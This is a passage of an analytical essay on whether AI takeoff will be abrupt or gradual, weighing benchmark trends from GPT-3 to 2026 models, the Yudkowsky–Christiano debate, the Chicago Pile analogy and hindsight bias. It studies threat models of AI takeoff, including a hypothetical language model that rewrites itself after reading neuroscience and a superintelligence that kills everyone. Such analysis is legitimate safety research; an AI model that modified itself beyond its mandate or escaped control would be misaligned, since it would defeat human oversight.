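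At a rate of 0.001 a year, one trend has a 0.6% chance of a large robust jump in six years, and ten independent trends have about a 6% chance of at least one. Judging by the history of technology, such a jump was unlikely between 2019 and 2024, so its absence is weak evidence.

Even the ten-year threshold is very hard to cross in a field that already moves fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Ten years at that pace is 17 doublings, so a ten-year jump would raise a one-hour horizon to about seventy working years. That would be closer to takeoff itself than to an early sign of it.

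A critic of abrupt takeoff can therefore be almost certain in advance that no model will make a ten-year jump on this measure before takeoff, so getting that prediction right is no great success. A lower threshold, perhaps one or two years, would make a better test. But it's important to set the threshold beforehand, because the most striking advances of 2019–2024 are about that size.

### GPT-3 on two measures

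Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about whom GPT-3 had surprised, which left open whether it broke a measured trend. The standard technical measure is language-modelling loss, which is high when a model predicts the next piece of a text badly and falls as it predicts better. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown and colleagues trained eight models of increasing size and found that the loss roughly followed a power law:

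L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is the computation used in training. Increasing it 100-fold multiplies the loss by 100^(−0.048), or about 0.80. GPT-3, the largest of the eight models, was close to the curve.

Among the same eight models, arithmetic ability jumped between the two largest. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), got two-digit additions right about half the time and harder sums less than 10% of the time. GPT-3, with 175 billion, got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. The same step up in size therefore looked smooth when measured by loss and abrupt when measured by three-digit addition.

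However, the loss curve is smooth in computation, and premise 3 is about time. If a laboratory suddenly spends a hundred times as much on training, loss can fall abruptly over time while still following the smooth curve. By Christiano's figure, OpenAI spent about a hundred times as much on GPT-3 as on GPT-2, which it had announced fifteen months earlier. If the computation in leading training runs was doubling every six months, a hundredfold increase would normally take 3.3 years, so GPT-3 was about two years ahead. It would also be about two years ahead on loss if earlier models had followed the same curve. But GPT-2 was cheap compared with the largest training runs of its day, so part of the increase was language modelling catching up with the rest of the field.

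GPT-3 was not a jump under the ten-year rule. Under a two-year rule it would be borderline, and whether it counted as a jump would depend on where you started the trend.

### Emergent abilities

GPT-3's arithmetic became a standard example in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of tasks on which models scored near chance over a range of sizes and then improved steeply. They argued that you could not have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

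A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rules produced most of the steepness. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens (words or parts of words), that a model gets credit only if all ten are right, and that accuracy on each token rises by five percentage points a year. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the per-token accuracy to the tenth power:

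| Year | Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 3% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 80% | 11% |
| 4 | 85% | 20% |
| 5 | 90% | 35% |
| 6 | 95% | 60% |

Whether the model of year 6 is ahead of trend depends on the metric and the kind of trend fitted. Its accuracy per token is exactly on trend. Its accuracy on whole answers rises 25 points, compared with an earlier average of 8 points a year, which puts it about two years ahead of a linear trend. But it is slightly behind an exponential trend fitted to the same whole-answer scores, which is the kind of trend AI Impacts tends to use in ambiguous cases.

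Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the whole answer to match, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct multiple-choice option highest. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the sudden rise in performance became gradual.

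Later work still found some thresholds. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against each model's training loss instead of its size. On some tasks, models stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring was continuous. Schaeffer and several colleagues found in 2024 that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option as well as the right one. Many of the reported abilities therefore seem to have been products of the scoring, but probably not all of them.

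The continuous measure is not necessarily the right one for the takeoff dispute. A company that wants its accounts added up cannot use a total with one wrong digit in ten, so usefulness may follow the steep column of the table more closely than the steady one. Different abilities also emerge at different model sizes, so if laboratories train steadily larger models, each ability can arrive suddenly while the average over hundreds of them rises smoothly.

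### The change of slope in 2024

The best-known average of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI, which produces the index, extends it back only to December 2021 in *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* and warns that values before 2023 are highly uncertain. There is no comparable record for 2019 and 2020.

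The index shows one possible jump between 2019 and 2024. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a long series of steps before they answer. They scored 135.8 and 136.6. The best earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 130 in June.

The size of this step depends on which earlier trend you choose. The record rose from 126.2 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130 in June 2024, or about 3 points a year. At that rate, o1-preview was about 1.7 years ahead. Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year, but its line includes models released after o1-preview. o1-preview was about six months ahead of that line, which stood at about 132.6 in the week of the release. The longer series rose about 8 points a year before the speed-up, and extending the June record at that rate also puts o1-preview about six months ahead.

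The line for non-reasoning models also has a 90% prediction interval. For that week it runs from about 127 to 138, and both September models are inside it. The full version of o1, released in December, scored 142.7, clearly above its interval of 129 to 139. If a jump means a score outside the interval, the jump came with o1 and not with the preview, though nobody had published that interval in 2024.

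The change of slope is easier to see than the step. Epoch AI finds that the record has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a collection of mathematics tests. Of the several kinds of curve the analysts compared, including a single straight line and a hyperbola, two separate straight lines best predicted data left out of the fit.

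The date of the slope change is less certain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration on the index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* warns that this kind of analysis looks for a single breakpoint, while real accelerations might be more continuous. The data probably aren't enough to distinguish a sudden change in September from one spread over most of the year.

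In the history of technology, a small step and a new rate of progress often occur together. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that somebody should check.

If smooth progress means staying close to the earlier trend, AI progress on this index stopped being smooth in 2024. By June 2026 the record was 162.5, about 19 points above the earlier trend line, or roughly three years of progress at the old rate. But the gap built up over nearly two years, and no single model accounted for most of it. Gradualists can say that they always expected acceleration, while believers in abrupt takeoff can point out that one new training method doubled the pace of the whole field within months. Premise 3 is true if it means that no system leapt many years ahead, but not if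 it means that the 2023 trend still predicted progress well at the end of 2024.

### 2025 and 2026 as a check

The years after 2024 offer one fairly clean test. Epoch AI fitted its trend line for reasoning models to data downloaded on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, so the prediction used no data from after the release. The line predicts a score of 165.3 for the release date, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Lee reports a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The record had risen by about 15 points a year since GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. OpenAI presented Astra as a major advance, and its score on this index was very close to the trend.

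Results on ARC-AGI-3 look very different. The test is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. On the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the puzzles), Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. People would surely cite that six-month rise as a jump.

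Under AI Impacts' rule, this episode is not a discontinuity. The July score can't be compared with an earlier trend, because every earlier score dates from the launch. By September there was a rough trend of about 7.4 points a month. Astra added 32.5 points, or 4.4 months of progress at that rate, in a little over one month, so it was three months ahead of the trend. One could reasonably object that the rule is too blunt for AI if this episode doesn't qualify. But designers of new tests usually choose tasks that current models fail, so scores are likely to climb from near zero whether takeoff is abrupt or gradual. It would therefore be odd to count each new test as fresh evidence for abrupt takeoff.

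METR's time horizon is harder to use because its doubling time depends on the period measured. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. An advance that looks several months early against the 196-day trend can be on schedule against the 89-day trend. METR corrected its model in March, which cut some recent values by up to 20%, and later estimates of the doubling time are about four months.

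The measure has also reached its ceiling. According to the website Globaia, METR's estimates rose to about 17 hours in April 2026, and METR regards anything above 16 hours as less reliable because its tasks are too short. Models with true horizons of 20 and 2,000 hours might be hard to tell apart, so the lack of a visible jump at the top of this chart in 2026 is hardly evidence that none occurred.

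Steady progress across the industry can also hide changes within individual laboratories. The thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no change in trend then, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, as far as one can tell from sparse data. Each company sped up once, and the index has followed whichever was ahead.

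In November 2026, METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had about doubled, according to Globaia's summary of the assessment. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models with different trend lines. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump with no change in slope, but a jump at the Mythos model family followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the same points quite well. There are too few points to tell whether there was a jump, a change of pace or both.

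### One advance on several measures

For older technologies, the size of a jump can depend heavily on the measure chosen and the trend fitted to earlier data. The first transatlantic telegraph put the speed of sending a 140-character message more than a century ahead of trend. But Grace notes that it needed 16 hours for 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The first nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fits the earlier data better.

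GPT-6 Astra is a recent example. Several of the comparisons below come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models.

| Measure | Earlier model | GPT-6 Astra | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 166 | On trend |
| Epoch's index for software engineering | 167 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 164 | No advance on the record |
| Artificial Analysis's coding index | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 points higher | A moderate step |
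| Hallucination rate on a test of knowledge | 92% | 51% | Sudden |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) | 62.7% | Sudden |
| ARC-AGI-3, harness with OpenAI's memory features | No comparable score | 99.9% | Nothing to compare it with |

The broad index rises evenly partly because of how its makers built it. The essay *General capability* points out that modelling assumptions determine how large an interval on the scale is, much as they do for IQ. Nobody knows whether the step from 150 to 166 is as large as the step from 134 to 150 in any sense that matters for takeoff. As in Alexander's thought experiment about IQ, a straight line on the index could correspond to explosive change in the world.

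Christiano's prediction was about usefulness, and the evidence on that is thinnest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the length of real tasks models can handle has grown much more slowly than METR's chart suggests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee. OpenAI's and Hong's results are about 2026, and no one collected comparable figures from 2019 to 2024, so for those years premise 3 is mostly a claim about benchmarks.

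### What choosing the measure does to the evidence

AI Impacts tried to exclude measures contrived to show a jump. Its example is weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street when her household discovered a cheap shop. AI benchmarks are seldom that contrived, but there are hundreds of them, and someone who picks one after seeing the results can usually find one that supports their view.

Suppose, for illustration, that each measure has a 10% chance of a jump over some period if takeoff will be abrupt and a 5% chance if it will be gradual, and that the measures are independent. If you name one measure beforehand and it jumps, the odds of abrupt takeoff double. If you instead search twenty measures, the chance that at least one jumps is 88% if takeoff will be abrupt and 64% if it will be gradual, so reporting that at least one jumped raises the odds by a factor of only 1.37. With fifty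 measures the factor is 1.08, so the jump provides almost no evidence.

A smooth graph that someone picked out of twenty is even weaker evidence, because they would almost certainly have found one on either view. But if they list all twenty measures beforehand and none jumps, the odds of abrupt takeoff fall by about two thirds. Real measures overlap heavily because the same few models set the records on most of them, so the true effect would be smaller.

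Nobody drew up such a list in 2019, but there is some interest in doing so now. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models in training (a measure derived from loss) has improved over time, and has proposed using it to track the pace of progress. A measure fixed in advance is much better than one picked afterwards. But GPT-3 looked less remarkable on loss than on any other measure, so loss could improve smoothly even if what models can do changed suddenly many times.

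## The reply that progress below the threshold says nothing about takeoff

Someone who expects abrupt takeoff can accept that AI progressed smoothly on every measure from 2019 to 2024 and still refuse to update. They can reply that abrupt takeoff is a claim about what happens once AI passes the critical threshold, and that AI stayed below it throughout those years. If so, early jumps and early smoothness were each as likely on the abrupt view as on the gradual one. This reply contradicts premise 2 of the symmetry argument, and if it is right, the argument fails however smooth the record was.

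### The nuclear pile

The usual illustration is Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite in 1942. Yudkowsky told the story in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, during his 2008 debate with Hanson. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The neutron multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. The team stacked the pile in layers, and Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57.

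A burst of neutrons changes in size by a factor of k^n over n generations. In 2021 Yudkowsky chose 0.999 and 1.001 as his example:

| Generations | Size of the burst if k = 0.999 | Size of the burst if k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

The two values of k differ by 0.2%, but after 10,000 generations the bursts differ by a factor of nearly 500 million.

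The real pile behaved similarly. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that Fermi ran it at a k of 1.0006. The radioactivity doubled every two minutes, growing about 16,000-fold in 28 minutes. Smaller heaps of the same bricks had only got warm. Someone who had tested those heaps without understanding them would have had years of reassuring data but could not have predicted what the next layer would do.

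This analogy concerns a single pile that goes from almost inert to extremely reactive as people add material. People sometimes confuse it with the jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons, which by 1945 were 4,500 times as potent as earlier explosives. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* points out that the analogy has nothing to do with that jump. It would be just as good if nuclear weapons had smoothly continued the trend in explosives.

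Yudkowsky used the two values of k to respond to Christiano's claim that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. He didn't deny the claim, but he thought the mediocre AI might come only a month earlier, or possibly an hour.

Christiano doesn't think AI research resembles a pile waiting to go critical, because human researchers already improve AI every year. In the pile's terms, k is already above 1 because of the humans, and AI gradually adds to it. He expects AI to take over from them at around the point where it improves AI as fast as they do, and he asked why it would instead overtake them only once it could double its capability in ten seconds. A reader of the exchange thought fire might be a better comparison. A pile has two separate quantities, the amount of uranium, which sets k, and the number of neutrons, which grows explosively, but the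 simplest models of self-improvement have only one, intelligence.

Anyone who knows what to measure also gets some warning from a pile. Stray splits keep supplying fresh neutrons, and each of these starts a chain with an average total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) splits. The total is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. These readings form a smooth curve that gets steeper, and it takes the right theory to work out from them when the pile will go critical. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* attributes a similar point to Yudkowsky, that progress which didn't look gradual at the time can look gradual afterwards, once you know which metric to graph.

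Nobody has the right theory for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares concede on their site that we can't model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions. So the pile shows that smooth progress is compatible with a threshold ahead, but not that AI has a threshold or that progress beforehand would look the same with or without one.

### Silence about early progress

Suppose that for 2019–2024 both views gave a 20% chance of jumps, a 60% chance of smooth progress and a 20% chance of a stall. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, and a credence of 0.5 in abrupt takeoff stays at 0.5 whatever happens. This is one of the two ways to restore consistency described earlier, and it is valid as probability. But it requires both views to give each outcome the same chance, and that doesn't follow just because a theory doesn't mention early progress.

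Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, defended the reply in a 2023 exchange with Christiano. Christiano asked what fast takeoff predicts about the economic value of AI systems before AGI. As Byrnes understood him, Christiano was treating the theory's lack of a prediction as a prediction spread evenly over a huge range. Byrnes objected that the law of conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. He thought it would be silly to say that the law predicts anything from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, and then count the measured half-life as evidence against the law. A physicist who accepts the law would use other knowledge to predict the half-life. Byrnes would likewise forecast AI revenue from what the systems can do and how big the markets are.

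The reply makes a good point about how to treat a theory that makes no prediction for a given period. If two people disagree only about the threshold, and they forecast the early years from the same knowledge of chips, data and budgets, their forecasts will be the same, so what happens in those years can't show which of them is right.

Yudkowsky's version of the reply is slightly different. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he says that his more confident claims are about what happens after AI "starts to rise out of the metaphorical atmosphere and the turbulence subsides". He thinks the end state is easier to predict than the path to it. One of his defenders later compared this to spaceflight, where people could use physics to predict that a probe would one day be sent to the Moon long before they could predict when, or what rockets would be able to do in five years.

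But a forecaster who is unsure about the path still disagrees with one who confidently predicts it. Christiano expected the value of Codex, OpenAI's programming model, to grow steadily, and he told Yudkowsky that someone who thinks anything could happen should be surprised each time the boring thing happens. Yudkowsky replied that he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. If Yudkowsky gave a third each to stagnation, steady improvement and a leap, and Christiano gave steady improvement 80%, then steady improvement would favour Christiano's forecast by 2.4 to 1.

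By Byrnes's reasoning, this loss might count only against Yudkowsky's skill at forecasting software and not against his view of takeoff, depending on where his uncertainty comes from. The defender who used the Moon comparison also said that Yudkowsky expects the field to get choppier as it approaches superintelligence and offered to bet, at least weakly, against any sufficiently ambitious collection of Christiano's smooth predictions. If Yudkowsky made that offer because of how he thinks AI works near the threshold, then he didn't consider smooth progress equally likely on both views, and he can't use this reply.

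A critic in the same discussion found the offer unimpressive because it left Christiano to make all the predictions. He thought Yudkowsky's view implied either no testable near-term predictions or only obvious ones. If the critic is right, that isn't evidence that the view is false, but it does mean Yudkowsky has no predictive successes to point to.

### Giving back the credit

The threshold reply applies to jumps as well as to smooth progress. If what happens below the threshold isn't evidence about takeoff, then AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 weren't evidence about it either. Christiano made this point to Yudkowsky. He was willing to believe that they disagreed about something with no consequences before the end, but in that case he didn't think Yudkowsky should claim credit for his own worldview's predictions or fault the opposing worldview for its predictions.

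This defence can lower someone's probability of abrupt takeoff more than accepting the evidence from smooth progress would. Suppose he started at 0.5 and then counted three striking results as evidence for abrupt takeoff, each doubling the odds. He is now at 8 to 1, or 0.89. A critic tells him that the smooth years since then should halve his odds. If he accepts this, he falls to 4 to 1, or 0.80. If he answers that nothing below the threshold is evidence, he avoids the halving but has to take back all three doublings, which returns him to 0.50.

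Someone who never counted striking AI results as evidence for abrupt takeoff gives up no evidence by making this reply. So the reply suits someone like Byrnes much better than it suits Yudkowsky, who treated AlphaGo as a sign of things to come and said in 2016 that the field was entering a jumpy phase.

Yudkowsky could try to keep the credit by saying the advances supported something else, such as his claim that simple methods are enough for powerful AI. Smooth progress doesn't count against that claim.

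This argument works only if whether simple methods are enough for general intelligence bears on how likely abrupt takeoff is. Suppose your credence that they are enough is 0.5, and that abrupt takeoff has a probability of 0.6 if they are and 0.3 if they aren't. Your credence in abrupt takeoff is then 0.45. If AlphaGo Zero triples the odds that simple methods are enough, your credence that they are rises to 0.75, and your credence in abrupt takeoff rises to 0.525. The argument then succeeds, but it uses a result from below the threshold as evidence about takeoff, which contradicts the claim that no such result can be evidence. If abrupt takeoff is equally likely whether or not simple methods are enough, the result isn't evidence about takeoff.

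A believer in abrupt takeoff might welcome this outcome. Much of the progress in 2019–2024 came from scaling up fairly simple methods, so those years could have raised his credence in this way even while the lack of jumps lowered it. But he would have to argue that simplicity makes abrupt takeoff more likely. Christiano, who found GPT-3 close to what he had expected, evidently doesn't think simplicity raises the likelihood by much.

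Someone who gives this reply can't also count sudden progress below the threshold as evidence for abrupt takeoff. When Yudkowsky cites how quickly machines went from losing to Go professionals to being out of human reach, he is appealing to the shape of the curve. If that shape counts as evidence for abrupt takeoff, slower or smoother curves must count against it.

### Money before the threshold

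Christiano also answered Byrnes more directly. He said you can have a theory of AGI that makes no predictions about earlier systems, but once you claim that takeoff will be fast, you are also predicting that earlier systems won't transform the world first. If they did, takeoff would be slow, whatever AGI did when it arrived. The tritium comparison fails here because the speed of takeoff, as Christiano uses the term, depends partly on what happens below the threshold.

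Byrnes agreed that he was making a prediction of this kind. He suggested that language models and similar systems might become about as important as the internet, the car or the printing press, and then plateau. Christiano asked where the plateau was, whether it could have been at $10 billion or $100 billion a year, and whether Byrnes for some reason put all his probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

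The answer determines when the evidence comes in. Suppose that on the gradual view the annual value of AI is certain to pass every level up to $10 trillion before AGI, while on the abrupt view it stops at some level below that, with each tenfold range within the limits equally likely. Starting from 0.5, credence in abrupt takeoff then falls as follows:

| Annual value that AI has reached | Plateau between $10 million and $10 trillion | Plateau between $1 billion and $10 trillion | Plateau between $1 trillion and $10 trillion |
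|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $100 billion | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| $1 trillion | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| $10 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Byrnes had a good reason to reject the left-hand column. Translation alone was a $60 billion industry, and tourists were using bad machine translation in the 1990s, so nobody sensible would have predicted a permanent plateau below $1 billion. He thought people should largely ignore the easy prediction that AI would pass $1 billion and focus on the controversial prediction that it would reach $100 trillion. Christiano agreed that the whole update might come late, as AI went from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, if that was the step Byrnes considered improbable. Someone who expects a plateau can therefore put off the test by predicting a high one, but their view loses much more support if AI passes it.

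Yudkowsky had made a similar prediction in 2021. Christiano described a world in which investors put trillions into AI, with revenues probably in the trillions too, and Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model because of regulation. He argued that a new vaccine takes a day to design but years to get permission to sell, so he didn't see where a broad AI boom would come from until AI was powerful enough to overthrow governments. He did not rule out 10% growth in world output from ordinary machine learning, though he said this would sound much more like Christiano's prophecy coming true.

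Christiano concluded that Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a very profitable model, even if they could do so with one that ended the world. That removed most of the tests Christiano had hoped for. It also means that trillions of dollars of investment would mainly refute Yudkowsky's views about bureaucracy. Yudkowsky added that a trillion dollars might go into what looks like AI research while the dangerous system is a "weird prototype off to one side".

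So heavy investment is evidence against the abrupt view as Yudkowsky held it in 2021, but it doesn't rule out the prototype. One commenter on Byrnes's later work put the update from the investment so far at only about 2 to 1. Even a small update conflicts with the pure form of the threshold reply, which implies that there should be none. That position is hard to maintain after saying that the abrupt view prohibited the investment.

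### A method other than language models

In 2025 Byrnes set out at length why he still expected foom, though he knew most AI safety researchers considered it extraordinarily unlikely or already refuted. He said they disagree because they expect large language models to scale to superintelligence and he doesn't. He estimated that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. Many of them will agree, if asked, that some new method could get there first, but they answer every other question on the assumption that this can't happen.

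His reasons go back to the exchange with Christiano. Byrnes thinks of general intelligence more as the ability to figure out how to do unfamiliar things than as knowing how to do many things. People working on a hard problem invent concepts that nobody has had before, notice where old beliefs conflict, and keep what they learn and build on it. Byrnes thought language models could do a little of this but would go wrong if run in an endless loop. A future system that could stay on track would keep working out more, somewhat as AlphaZero kept improving by playing against itself. He guessed that once it was common knowledge how to build such systems, it might take two years or less to get a radically superhuman one.

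Byrnes gives the most convincing form of the threshold reply, because he explains why the years below the threshold are uninformative. The smooth curves of 2019–2024 mostly track language models. If some other method leads to takeoff, the shape of those curves is weak evidence about it, just as the steady improvement of steam engines was weak evidence about the atomic pile. Byrnes also loses little by making this reply, since his case doesn't rest on past jumps.

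He does make a different prediction that could fail. He expected systems based on language models to level off at helping capable people without replacing them, and he said he could be totally wrong. If such systems go on to do research by themselves, he loses his reason for setting the smooth curves aside. The evidence against him would then be the level of capability language models reached, whether they reached it smoothly or in jumps.

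The commenter who estimated the 2-to-1 update disagreed with Byrnes for reasons that mostly don't depend on language models. New technologies usually work badly before they work well, and developers will probably reach each milestone first by using a lot of computing power. Both would make progress under a new method more continuous. He gave only about a 3% chance that a small team with modest hardware would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks. But he gave about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there would be a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress, and he thought people in AI safety somewhat underrate that possibility.

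Smooth progress in language models could also lead to the new method. In the 2023 discussion, a commenter who had moved from neuroscience to machine learning imagined a slightly better language model reading the neuroscience literature, finding useful mechanisms and adding them to itself. After enough additions, it would improve quickly without further help. The whole process might take a few days, and every published graph could be smooth until it began.

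### Gradual progress and danger

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Clara Collier complains in *More Was Possible*, her review for Asterisk, that roughly the first two thirds of the book tell the story as Yudkowsky and others told it between 2005 and 2008, and that "Some things have happened since then." Readers took her to be claiming that gradual progress will keep us safe. In a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to the review, she said that she had deliberately not spent much time defending gradualism and didn't think gradual progress meant we would definitely be fine. Her objection was that the book tries to prove that no current plan can work, which is harder than showing that the plans might fail.

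In the discussion of *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill similarly denied believing that things will be totally fine as long as AI capability trends don't change.

People often use "progress has been smooth" as shorthand for "the danger is smaller than Yudkowsky said", but the symmetry argument supports only a conclusion about the shape of takeoff. Yudkowsky has long treated these as separate questions. In 2021 he considered several ways AI might earn a lot of money or even double the world economy before the end, and answered each with some version of "so what, everyone still dies". If he means it, lower credence in abrupt takeoff should change his estimate of the danger only a little. Others disagree. *Why are we worried about ASI if current techniques will not lead to an intelligence explosion* complains of a "bait and switch",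 in which people argue that slow takeoff is dangerous by listing problems that we could deal with in normal ways.

### Whether takeoff has begun

In another 2025 discussion, one participant made a simpler version of the reply, asking what evidence from the years since Christiano's essay could have settled the debate about takeoff speeds. World output had not gone through the four-year doubling in Christiano's test, and AI had had no discernible effect on output. Takeoff in this sense had not started, so people had had little chance to see whether it would be slow.

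Someone answered that takeoff probably had begun, under conditions that the old models didn't anticipate. AI had turned out to be very uneven, and programs that fell short of AGI were already better than most people in some areas and were speeding up programming and mathematics. The original participant replied that Christiano's argument was about the effect on society. Christiano had expected incredibly powerful AI to arrive in a world where AI had already raised growth to perhaps 50% a year, and where "crazy stuff is already happening". The world clearly hadn't changed that much, the participant argued, so anyone who thinks takeoff is under way, or that AGI is only a couple of years off, should expect a takeoff that Christiano would call fast.

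Suppose the first one-year doubling of world output begins in January 2029. For takeoff to count as slow by Christiano's definition, output must also double in the four years before that. If it grows 3% in each of 2025 and 2026, it has to grow about 37% in each of the next two years. So the sooner someone expects overwhelmingly powerful AI, the less time they leave for that earlier doubling, however smooth progress on benchmarks has been.

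Even if takeoff hasn't begun, there can already be evidence about how abrupt it will be. Christiano and AI Impacts both described early jumps that would have moved them towards the abrupt view, and those jumps could have come long before any doubling of output. The participant's own wording, that people haven't had much chance to observe evidence, is about right.

Yudkowsky joined the discussion and confirmed that he had made a related mistake. He had underestimated how long AI would take to go from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein". He conceded nothing about the vast space above Einstein. Another participant then asked why current systems should be described as "apparently a village idiot" at all, since they may lack whatever let humans change the world. If they do lack it, the slow climb that Yudkowsky got wrong also took place below the threshold.

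## Hindsight and the reinterpretation of old predictions

Yudkowsky admitted that AI took longer than he expected to get from village-idiot to Einstein-level intelligence. Most arguments about what the two views predicted don't end in an admission. A believer in abrupt takeoff says he never expected early jumps, and a critic says the believer would have counted them as evidence for his view. Both are describing what someone would have thought in 2018, but they already know what happened afterwards. Psychologists have tested how well people reconstruct earlier expectations once they know the outcome, and the results give reason to doubt both accounts.

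### Recovering an earlier opinion

Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight* reports three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had happened, with a different outcome for each group, so most of these sentences were false.

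Students who read no outcome gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the average rose from 21% to 38% among students told that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with four events, and students gave the reported outcome a higher probability in all 24 comparisons. The average gain was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. The reported outcome also affected which facts students thought mattered. On a seven-point scale, students told of a British victory rated the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.8, while those told of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.1.

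Some of this could be learning. Fischhoff grants that a judge who had seen four wars just like this one, two of them won by the Gurkhas, should raise his estimate after hearing of another Gurkha victory. Similarly, a forecaster who watched AI from 2019 to 2024 may have learned something about how research works and may now have better reasons to think smooth progress was likely, but that doesn't show what he thought in 2018.

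In the second experiment, eighty students learned an outcome and were asked to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their probabilities for the reported outcome were 9.2 points too high on average, hardly better than when students weren't asked to ignore it. In the third, students who knew an outcome guessed how other students, who didn't know it, had answered. Their guesses were 8.7 points too high. A believer explaining what he would have said about smooth progress is doing the task from the second experiment, while a critic guessing what the believer would have said is doing the one from the third.

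Making a forecast in advance doesn't help much if you later rely on memory for what it was. In another study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened.

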